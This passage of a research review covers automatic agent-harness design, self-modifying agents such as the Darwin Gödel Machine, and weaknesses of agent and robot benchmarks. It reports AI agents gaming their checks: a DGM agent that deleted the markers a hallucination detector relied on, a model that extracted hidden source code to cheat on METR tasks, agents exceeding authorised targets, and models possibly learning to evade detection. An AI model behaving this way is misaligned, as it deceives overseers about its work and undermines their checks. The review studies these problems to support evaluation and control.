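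To prevent overfitting, RRSI restricts what the search may keep. Each round allows fewer changes per candidate, which makes it easier to tell which change helped. A second model reads each proposed edit and rejects any that mentions a task's name, specific values or answers. Before the search starts, the system runs the unchanged harness several times to measure how much its score varies by chance. It later rejects any candidate that scores below the best so far by more than that amount. A candidate that uses more computation must also score higher, and the system marks for deletion any parts that no longer help.

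Without either group of restrictions, the search scored 92.8 on its own tasks and 40.3 on the other benchmarks, nearly the same pattern as Meta-Harness, so the restrictions seem to cause the improvement. They also cut the harness's use of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from 3.80 million to 2.42 million per attempt, but the starting harness needed only 1.56 million. RRSI raised the average on the other benchmarks by about 10 per cent and token use by 55 per cent, so if tokens are a fair guide to cost, it would fail El and colleagues' test too. It could still be worthwhile where mistakes are expensive.

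#### Breaking what already worked

Changing a harness can also make an agent fail at tasks it used to complete. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, write the net change in the success rate as

Δ = (1 − p₀)*r* − p₀*q*

where p₀ is the old success rate, *r* is the share of old failures that the new harness fixes, and *q* is the share of old successes that it breaks. Take a harness that fixes 40 per cent of failures and breaks 20 per cent of successes. An agent that used to succeed half the time gains 10 points. One that used to succeed 80 per cent of the time loses 8. The better the agent is to begin with, the more careful its designer has to be.

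They tested this by searching on 100 programming tasks from one benchmark and measuring the results on another, DeepSWE. The starting harness solved 73.2 per cent of the DeepSWE tasks. Meta-Harness turned failures into successes in 12.7 per cent of all runs but successes into failures in 16.8 per cent, a net loss of 4.1 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues had searched on some DeepSWE tasks and tested on others, Meta-Harness had made a small gain. As with the legal tasks, performance seems to depend on whether the test tasks resemble those used in the search.

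RRSI gained only 0.3 points in this test. However, none of its candidates had met its conditions for acceptance, so Xia, Wang and colleagues tested the one that had scored best during the search. In normal use, RRSI would have kept the starting harness.

TransHarness, their own method, adds advice at particular moments and leaves the rest of the harness unchanged. A model compares a successful and a failed run on the same task and finds where they diverged. It then writes a trigger that recognises similar situations and guidance for the agent. One early piece of guidance was to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model narrowed this to failures caused by the agent's own change, so that the agent wouldn't repair unrelated code. The system replays each trigger on old runs and discards it if it fires almost everywhere or more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

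This fixed about as many runs as the other methods (13.0 per cent) but broke fewer (9.7 per cent), for a net gain of 3.2 points. Some of these fixes and breakages are due to chance, because an agent run twice with the same harness doesn't always succeed at the same tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points, so this result alone doesn't establish an improvement. Scores rose by between 1.1 and 7.9 points in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark that Xia, Wang and colleagues tried, which is more encouraging, although these combinations share many of the same tasks.

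TransHarness lowered the score on DeepSWE by 3.2 points when it had only 25 tasks to learn from, and by 2.4 points when it had 50.

### When automatic design helps

Automatic design is most promising for long tasks with frequent, reliable feedback, such as the long games, where better tools or memory would let the model do something it currently can't. It is also reasonable for a company with a steady supply of similar work, such as legal documents, because the company can spread the cost of the search over many uses and doesn't need the harness to work elsewhere.

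The case for designing a harness automatically is much weaker when the agent already does well with a simple one, or when nobody can reliably tell good results from bad ones. If a test can identify a correct answer, running the agent several times is an obvious first step. It requires no search and doesn't change the harness, so there is no new code to check.

Anyone who runs a search should keep some tasks out of it, including some from outside the benchmark if the agent will do other kinds of work. They should check the average score and which tasks the agent used to solve but now fails. A person can also read the changes to check whether the search has copied in answers or task names, as RRSI's second model does.

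It is less clear how automatic design compares with human design. These experiments usually leave the human-written harness unchanged while the search uses millions of tokens to improve the other one. An engineer with the same budget, reading the same failed runs, might do better or worse than the search. Xia, Wang and colleagues cite one relevant result from another benchmark, HarnessOpt-Bench, where a simple harness improved by search still did worse than the mature harness OpenCode with the same model on the same tasks.

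## Experiments with agents that change themselves

In most of the searches described so far, a meta-agent wrote the designs and a separate agent carried them out. An agent can also do both jobs by editing its own program. This idea is older than language models, and it originally included a strict safeguard that required the agent to prove a change was worth making before making it.

### From proofs to benchmark scores

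Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

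u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present code)

The machine runs the rewrite only after it proves the inequality. The rewrite may replace everything, including the searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality includes the option of keeping the present code and finding a better rewrite later, so the proof shows that switching now is better than continuing to look.

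The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The machine must therefore miss some useful changes because it cannot prove they are useful, and with limited time and memory it must miss many more. This didn't trouble Schmidhuber, who argued that people could not do much either where no proof of benefit exists. But engineers often make unproven changes by trying them and measuring the result.

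Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that an extra testing tool may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another, so nobody can prove in advance that adding the tool is an improvement. Their system, the DGM, instead tries each change on a programming benchmark.

Unlike a proof, which covers every situation the axioms allow, a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the test and depends partly on luck. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will typically score three or four percentage points too high or too low on a sample of 200, and a search that keeps the best of many candidates tends to favour those whose scores were raised by luck. Even a proof would protect only what the utility function includes. A benchmark has to define the goal, represent the situations the agent will meet, and supply the evidence that a change helped.

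### How the DGM works

The DGM begins with a single coding agent, a frozen language model with two tools. One runs commands and the other views and edits files. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few working descendants are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
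3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents on one of the benchmarks go on to a total of 200.
5. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of faults in Python projects, up from 20.0 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than the leading commercial agents.

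These scores come from tasks that the search also used to compare agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the agent evolved on Polyglot solved 30.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues also tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent, while the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent.

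Moving the agents to other language models gave uneven results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. With the same model on Polyglot, the improved agent scored 36.8 per cent and the starting agent 35.6 per cent. That gain of 1.2 points is little evidence that the improvements generalise, though Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs that they do.

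The starting agent was deliberately basic and could change a file only by overwriting all of it. The DGM gave it tools for viewing selected lines and replacing specific passages. It also had the agent make several attempts and use another model to choose the best one, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

#### Which parts mattered

Zhang and colleagues reran the search with parts removed.

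| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, builds only on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every edit, the search worked much like Meta Agent Search, whose designer never improves. It still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the progress didn't require the agent to get better at changing itself. The archive mattered more. Without it, a bad edit became the basis for all later ones, and the search made almost no progress.

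There is more direct evidence that the DGM got better at editing itself. On SWE-bench, 51.3 per cent of the agents it generated could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent wrote every edit. But nearly half of the DGM's edits to itself still produced an agent that could no longer edit code. Such failures are harmless in a sandbox that discards them, but would be serious in an agent in use. The SWE-bench comparisons may also depend on chance, since a run took about two weeks and Zhang and colleagues report variation between runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

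### A perfect score without the repair

Zhang and colleagues also describe a case in which the score rose but the problem remained. Without running anything, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text, including a report that all tests had passed. The researchers used the DGM to try to fix this. The agent's software marked real tool calls in the log, and a detector looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate an invented call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2.

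One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried methods such as deleting invented results from the text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't fixed the problem. It had removed the markers the detector relied on, against its instructions. Selecting by score alone would have favored this second agent.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent while it modified itself, and they report that such cases were more frequent when they left the code visible. Hiding it was not enough here because the detector relied on records that the agent produced. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to audit published runs of five systems, including the DGM. The model flagged changes in all five as compromising the integrity of the process.

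### Letting the agent edit the improvement procedure

The DGM is built on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself. Later researchers have tried to weaken that assumption. One successor listed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

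The assumption is least plausible outside programming, because an agent that learns to write better poetry has not learned to edit its own code. The DGM also relies on a fixed, hand-written procedure for turning test results into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* removes this restriction by letting the agent rewrite the part of itself that proposes changes. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both systems.

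On Polyglot, the new system did no better than the DGM. It improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the DGM had gone from 14.2 to 30.7. The researchers then gave it two other tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the reward functions had to make the robot walk forward, and in the final test they had to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores from five runs on unseen tasks, with human-written solutions for comparison.

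| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions that people adapted to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Human-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so the gain looks larger than it was. The hyperagent's lead over the adapted DGM is not statistically significant, but the result does show that the hyperagent could do the adaptation that people had to do for the DGM. The hyperagent also found a better kind of solution to the robot task, because its rewards usually made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM's often made it just stand tall.

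To test whether the agents had learned to improve agents in general, the team moved them to a new job, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. With 50 attempts, the original proposing part produced a median improvement of zero, while proposing parts that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks produced substantial improvements. The evolved parts had acquired general habits, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking performance. The team doesn't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

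*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) uses one frozen language model at three levels. The model plays text-based games through a harness, rewrites that harness, and rewrites the strategy for rewriting it. The program that runs the top level is fixed, and the agent doesn't control the scores or which tasks Zhou holds back for testing.

Average progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI, 33.0 in Crafter, 25.0 in TextWorld and 15.0 in MiniHack. It didn't improve in the NetHack Learning Environment, which was too hard for the model and gave the search too little feedback. On unseen tasks from two parts of another game, BabaIsAI, the best scores were 0.98 and 1.00 out of 1.

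Zhou turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning while it played and turned it on while it rewrote the harness. This holds the model's ability during play constant, but users would normally let the model reason. With reasoning on, an evolved harness might help less, because it may partly supply reasoning that the model could do itself.

### Changes in behaviour that nobody scored

A search can also change behaviour that its score doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that departs from what people intended and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They found it even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and some introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools.

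Memory could do this without anyone intending harm. For example, a customer-service agent might record that people rate it more highly when it skips an identity check. The note is accurate, but following it would lead the agent to skip more checks. A company that tracks only ratings would see them rise and would not notice the skipped checks.

Zhang and colleagues monitored the DGM's agents and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. But the scores in their main experiments measured only programming, so the search could not use them to reject an unsafe change that left programming ability intact. The researchers acknowledge that repeated self-modification could amplify a fault that the benchmark doesn't capture.

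#### Losing old abilities as tools are added

An agent can also get worse at its old tasks when it is given something useful, such as a new tool. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The researchers added tools, written procedures called skills, or specialist agents in three to six stages, starting with those that the most tasks needed. At each stage, they ran a fresh copy of the system on the new tasks and all the earlier ones. The old tasks stayed the same, and everything needed to solve them was still available.

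Performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1 per cent as the agent accumulated tools, by 13.8 per cent as it accumulated skills and by 46.4 per cent as it accumulated specialist agents. The agent had more options to choose from, most of them irrelevant to the task. The model's weights hadn't changed, so this problem differs from the forgetting that can happen when a network trains on new data. The drop may have been largest with specialist agents because the lead agent had no tools of its own and had to find the right specialists, delegate to them and coordinate their work.

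The researchers supplied these additions, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when an agent writes its own tools. The result probably also applies to an agent that keeps adding to a library, because the problem comes from the number of tools to choose from, not from who made them. The decline may be steeper than in a well-managed product, where a developer could remove or revise tools, which Ke and colleagues never did.

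Letting the agents learn as the harness grew didn't reliably help. Memories and procedures that suited a small set of tools could mislead an agent once it had more tools. Methods that preserved old abilities sometimes made it harder to use new ones.

### An agent's forecasts about its own edits

A reviewer short of time might ask the agent which tasks an edit will fix and which it will break. The answer's usefulness depends on how often such predictions are correct. For example, an agent might predict 30 fixes and 20 regressions (tasks that used to succeed and now fail), but only ten of those fixes and two of those regressions might happen.

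Given that record, the agent's explanation of why an edit will help is only a hypothesis, even if it reads well. A reviewer who approves edits based on these explanations would expect three times as many fixes as the agent delivers.

Most of the regression warnings are false alarms, which waste time but do no damage. Regressions that come without a warning matter more, and counting false alarms doesn't show how many there are. If an edit breaks ten tasks and the agent's list of 20 includes two of them, a reviewer who retests only the list will miss the other eight. The list would still be better than a random one if the edit broke far fewer than a tenth of all tasks, so it could help a reviewer decide what to test first, but not what to leave out.

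### A robot policy that learns from its failures

Robots need safeguards while they learn because a wrong movement can break things. One approach is a runtime shield, which corrects unsafe movements just before the robot makes them. The shield doesn't change the robot's policy, so the robot keeps attempting the movement that the shield blocks. In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up an onion without disturbing some bottles. The shield kept pulling the gripper away from the bottles, and therefore away from the onion, until time ran out.

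*Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrections as training data instead. In its system, FailBank, the policy acts without interference while a fixed safety module records the corrections it would have made. After the attempt, the system uses the outcome to discard corrections that don't seem useful. It also keeps some uncorrected movements from successful attempts, so that training doesn't damage what already works. All these records go into a growing bank.

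In each round, FailBank trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on top of the original network. The new policy π replaces the current one only if it passes two checks on records that played no part in training:

L(π) / L(π₀) ≤ τ₁ and D(π) ≤ τ₂

Here L is the prediction error, π₀ is the original policy, D is the average change in the first movement the policy chooses, and τ₁ and τ₂ are fixed limits. The checks stop the policy from differing too much from one that people have already tested, but they don't measure whether the robot does its job better.

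Cui and colleagues collected attempts on one task and tested the result on ten, using two related vision-language-action models, π0 and π0.5. The "cost" in the table measures unwanted contact that the policy caused.

| Policy | π0.5: success | π0.5: cost | π0: success | π0: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0% | 47.76 | 47.5% | 10.62 |
| Original with shield | 49.1% | 29.01 | 44.9% | 6.27 |
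| FailBank | 74.5% | 30.76 | 54.4% | 8.09 |

FailBank was more successful than the shield but allowed slightly more contact. Its results also varied a lot across tasks and models. Success and cost both improved in only eight of the 20 combinations, so anyone planning to use such a policy for a particular job would have to test it on that job.

FailBank's safety module had an advantage in the comparison because the simulator gave it the exact position of every object during data collection, while the shield had to work out positions from images. The finished policy needs only images and data on the robot's own position, but a team repeating the training in a real kitchen would have to measure the objects' positions some other way.

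### Evaluators, gates and version records

Researchers have tried several ways to control self-modification, the most basic of which is to put the evaluator where the agent can't alter it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend the same for the logs. In the DGM's false repair, the agent left the detector alone and changed the evidence the detector used, which shows why the logs matter as much as the evaluator.

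An acceptance gate is a test that a change must pass before the system keeps it. Self-Harness compares results before and after an edit, while HarnessBank also checks that the new code actually runs, which catches edits that appear to help only by chance. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, Shah and Kathrotia found that gated edits to one module at a time did better than rewriting the whole harness and used far fewer tokens. The two approaches differ in the size of their edits as well as in the gate, so the gate may explain only part of the improvement. Edits made by people need gates too. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits of dozens of human-maintained harness releases in which manual tuning frequently stalled or broke tasks that had worked before.

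A gate can also be too strict. The lineage of the DGM's best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents, and a rule against any decline would have ended that lineage. A search can use a loose gate to choose which versions to build on, as long as a much stricter one decides which agents in the archive are released to users. EvoHarnessBench's results suggest that the stricter gate should rerun old tasks with every current tool installed, although doing so after each edit takes a lot of compute.

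If a bad change gets through, someone has to find and undo it. Zhang and colleagues kept a full record of the DGM's code changes and test results, so they could trace where a feature came from and return to an earlier agent. They ran the agents only in a sandbox, so they haven't tested the record on a fault that appears only in real use.

Undoing an update is simple in FailBank, because the original network never changes and the system can discard the adapter. But FailBank keeps the records it has collected even when it rejects the policy trained on them, so any misleading records will also be in the next round's training data. An operator who restores an earlier version of such an agent therefore also has to check the records stored since then, or the next update may bring the fault back.

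## What present tests of agents fail to measure

An acceptance gate, like a decision to release a robot or buy a software agent, is only as reliable as the test behind it. Recent audits describe agents whose high scores fell when a camera moved, when an unfamiliar partner joined in, or when somebody ran the same model in different software. Robot studies often have too few trials to reveal an uncommon failure, and even a large set of trials can go out of date if the agent keeps editing itself.

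### Conditions outside the test

Many researchers test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released models on it, with 6,000 attempts each. All six succeeded in between 96.5 and 98.1 per cent of attempts, so these scores alone give a buyer little reason to prefer one.

The researchers then gave the same models two altered versions of the tasks, without further training. LIBERO-Plus changes the camera position, the robot, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. LIBERO-Para rewords the instruction but keeps the scene the same.

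| Model | Standard tasks | Changed scenes | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 85.3% | 71.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.9% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 70.7% | 51.2% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 73.9% | 75.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 80.5% | 70.5% |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from 1.58 points on the standard tasks to 14.62 in changed scenes and 31.08 with reworded instructions. Wang, Rao and colleagues consider only the runs of π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM close enough to the official procedure for a strict comparison. The gap grew in much the same way among those three, from 1.36 points to 14.62 and 23.10.

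The best and worst models differed by 1.58 points, but the worst failed almost twice as often, 3.5 per cent of the time against 1.9 per cent. The ranking on standard tasks poorly predicted the ranking in changed scenes, where Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fell from first place to fifth.

Success also depends on what is changed. The six models averaged 95 per cent under different lighting but only 58 per cent with a different camera position. Sensitivity to camera position may not matter in a factory with fixed cameras, but it would in a home. Two tests of the same ability can also rank models differently. Cosmos Policy came second on LIBERO-Plus's own reworded instructions, which the table leaves out, but fifth on LIBERO-Para.

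#### Good movements towards the wrong object

A robot that ignores language could still pass a test that only rewords its instructions, because the correct action doesn't change. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same but asked for a different object that was also in view and within reach. In simulation, four models went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the requested one in at most 13 per cent. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original object 80.8 per cent of the time and GR00T N1.7 did so 94.2 per cent of the time.

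The team also replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. On LIBERO's object tasks, FastWAM still completed the original task 87 per cent of the time. On a group of tasks that share one scene and differ only in the goal, no model exceeded 12 per cent. The models therefore use language when the scene leaves the task open, but they largely did not need it where training had paired each scene with a single task. An ordinary success rate would not have revealed this.

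Looking inside a robot's network could mislead a checker, because the network can contain the right information without acting on it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal activity. The classifiers accurately identified the object named in the instruction, even though the robot usually reached for another one.

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to pick up a named object from among five. When each object stayed within a few centimetres of its usual place, the robot succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts. When the objects could be anywhere on the table, it succeeded in 2, even after training on 100,000 demonstrations.

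In another test, each object appeared in three of five areas during training and in the other two during testing. Success fell from 44 per cent to zero, but the share of attempts in which the robot picked up any object fell only from 57 to 31 per cent. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that grasping holds up better than following the instruction. The evidence is weaker for objects scattered over the whole table, because the robot picked up anything in only 12 per cent of those attempts. They advise scoring the grasp and the choice of object separately, which would help a checker find out what went wrong in either case.

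### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train by self-play can develop habits that work only with copies of themselves. In Overcooked, a cooperative video game, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. One of the standard kitchens is a ring, which a cook can walk round in either direction. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of its agents preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. Either habit works if both cooks share it, but cooks going in opposite directions will get in each other's way.

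Earlier Overcooked studies found that self-play agents often failed with new partners. One remedy, fictitious co-play, trains an agent with a pool of partners, including half-trained ones that stand in for less skilled people. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that DeepMind released in 2021, supplies ready-made bots as test partners.

According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues, more than 700 papers have used the cooking game Overcooked to study how agents work with new partners, and almost all of them tested the agents only in kitchens where they had trained. Their method, CECP, varies both the partners and the kitchens. It first trains several partners by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens, then trains a new agent with all of them. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating what its partner will do.

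Seventy-three people played with CECP and five rival agents in two kitchens. CECP scored highest in both, and the players rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. In 100 new kitchens, agents that had trained in a single kitchen failed. In a simpler game, two agents have to meet at the same goal. An agent trained by self-play in many versions of this game coped with new goal positions, but when its partner was also new, it scored about half as much as CECP. Training in varied environments therefore did not make up for a lack of varied partners.

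These sessions were too short to show how people and agents would adapt to each other over weeks. They are still more informative than cross-play, the usual and easier alternative, in which researchers pair agents produced by the same method from different random starts. Such agents may share habits that people don't have. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study with 40 human players, agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents.

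Hu, Hady and colleagues distinguish how well a learning method adapts from how well a finished policy adapts. A team might be able to retrain its method for any new partner, but a customer who receives one frozen policy needs to know how well that policy works with new partners.

#### Language models that work together

A language model may work badly even with a copy of itself. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. In the paired test, each agent saw a different half of the squares, and the two had to agree on every move through ordinary conversation. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone.

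Splitting the information explains only part of the difficulty. When a single agent received both half-maps, only about a third of the models did worse than with the full maze, so for most of them the difficulty came from the conversation. In one exchange between two copies of Grok 3, one copy gave positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order, so the copies did not detect the mistake immediately.

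When Davidson and colleagues paired different models, the result depended heavily on which one spoke first. A strong model could help a weaker one by handling just the opening messages. A test of a mixed pair should therefore include both orders. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) similarly has game-playing agents swap starting positions with each partner.

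*CooperBench* (2026) found a comparable problem in programming. For every model in the study, two agents that each wrote one feature of a program succeeded less often than one agent that wrote both. Models that sent more messages reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't succeed more often. Newer models may do better in both tests, but a high score for working alone is not evidence that they will.

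### What a score belongs to

People usually report a score under the model's name, although it also depends on the harness and the scoring rule. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same unpublished set of games.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests every company's models with its Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. Astra's two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but this hardly affects the comparison, because with the adapter Astra scored 98.6 per cent at the highest setting and 96.7 per cent with reasoning set to "none". The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper,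 at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but it uses the same settings in its products, so that figure is more relevant to its customers.

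Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. However, the article's headline understates the model's contribution. With similar help from its harness, Sol scored 38.3 per cent, and that was on the public games, where it had also done better under the Standard harness. Much of the difference between Sol and Astra must therefore come from the model.

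The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and the adapter is better for predicting how a product with the same features will perform. A company that builds its own harness can't rely on the score from either and has to test the combination of model and harness it will use.

#### Three answers from one set of runs

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

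METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The usual rule, which counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, probably underrates Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The lenient rule, which counts them as successes, gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the evidence on several of the longest tasks. The rate of cheating may matter more than any of these estimates to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a job, but METR warns that the rate can depend on the harness's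 prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

#### Shared platforms, leaderboards and checklists

Robot scores can also differ widely between papers, even when the model and benchmark have the same names. *XPolicyLab* (2026) lists FastWAM's success rate on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, as 77.8 per cent in clean scenes and 1.9 per cent in randomised ones. Jiang, Cao and colleagues report 91.9 and 91.8 per cent. For π0.5, the two sources report similar rates in clean scenes (70.7 and 72.8 per cent) but not in randomised ones (46.0 and 71.3 per cent). This may be because only one team's copies of the models had been trained on randomised scenes.

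XPolicyLab is a shared platform that removes some causes of such differences. Without a shared platform, researchers write separate software to connect each policy to each test, and these programs may differ in how they order the colours in an image or scale a gripper command. XPolicyLab standardises these conventions. It also reduces the number of connecting programs needed for 42 policies and three test settings from 126 (42 × 3) to 45 (42 + 3). The shared conventions make scores easier to compare, but they don't ensure that two teams test the same trained copy of a policy or that the tests resemble real use.

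Leaderboards can also report more than one number. ARC Prize now labels each score with its harness and publishes the cost at each reasoning setting, so readers can see which combination produced a score. Checklists serve a similar purpose before a result enters a table. Wang, Rao and colleagues record the trained copy, the commands and any departure from the official procedure, and a new entry must meet a list of requirements before it counts in strict comparisons. These practices show where a number came from, but they don't add conditions, partners or trials that the test lacked.

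### Too few trials

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. Its true success rate could be well below 90 per cent, because 20 trials can go unusually well by luck. A common way to calculate the range of plausible rates is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials (*p* = 0.9, *n* = 20) has a range of about 70 to 97 per cent, and one that succeeds in 14 of 20 has a range of about 48 to 85 per cent. The ranges overlap widely, and the difference of four successes could easily be chance. Measuring a success rate near 90 per cent to within about five points takes roughly 140 trials.

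Rare failures need many more. If an agent fails in a fraction *f* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95 per cent level:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even at 1 in 1,000, a robot that does 500 jobs a day would fail about once every two days, and at 1 per cent it would fail about five times a day.

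Robot studies rarely run enough trials to rule out frequent failures. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. Even 15 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 18 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to reports of good behaviour. OpenAI's announcement of Astra describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Astra is very likely better on this test, but how high its true rate could still be depends on the number of cases. With fifty cases, it could be as high as about 6 per cent. METR also cautions that a model may misbehave less visibly once it has learned to evade detection, and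 says it could become more concerned about future models if they show far fewer signs of misbehaviour than Sol did.

#### Counting the right thing

Running many trials gives little information about how an agent will handle new partners or tasks if the trials include only a few of them. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* runs 120 episodes for each evaluation, but with only 12 partners. Even if an agent did well with all 12, as many as 22 per cent of similar partners could still cause it trouble. The 6,000 attempts behind each LIBERO score came from just 40 tasks, so they give little information about performance on other tasks. METR's test suite has 228 tasks, but The Decoder reports that only five are meant to take 16 hours or more, which helps explain why METR's estimates for long tasks are unstable.

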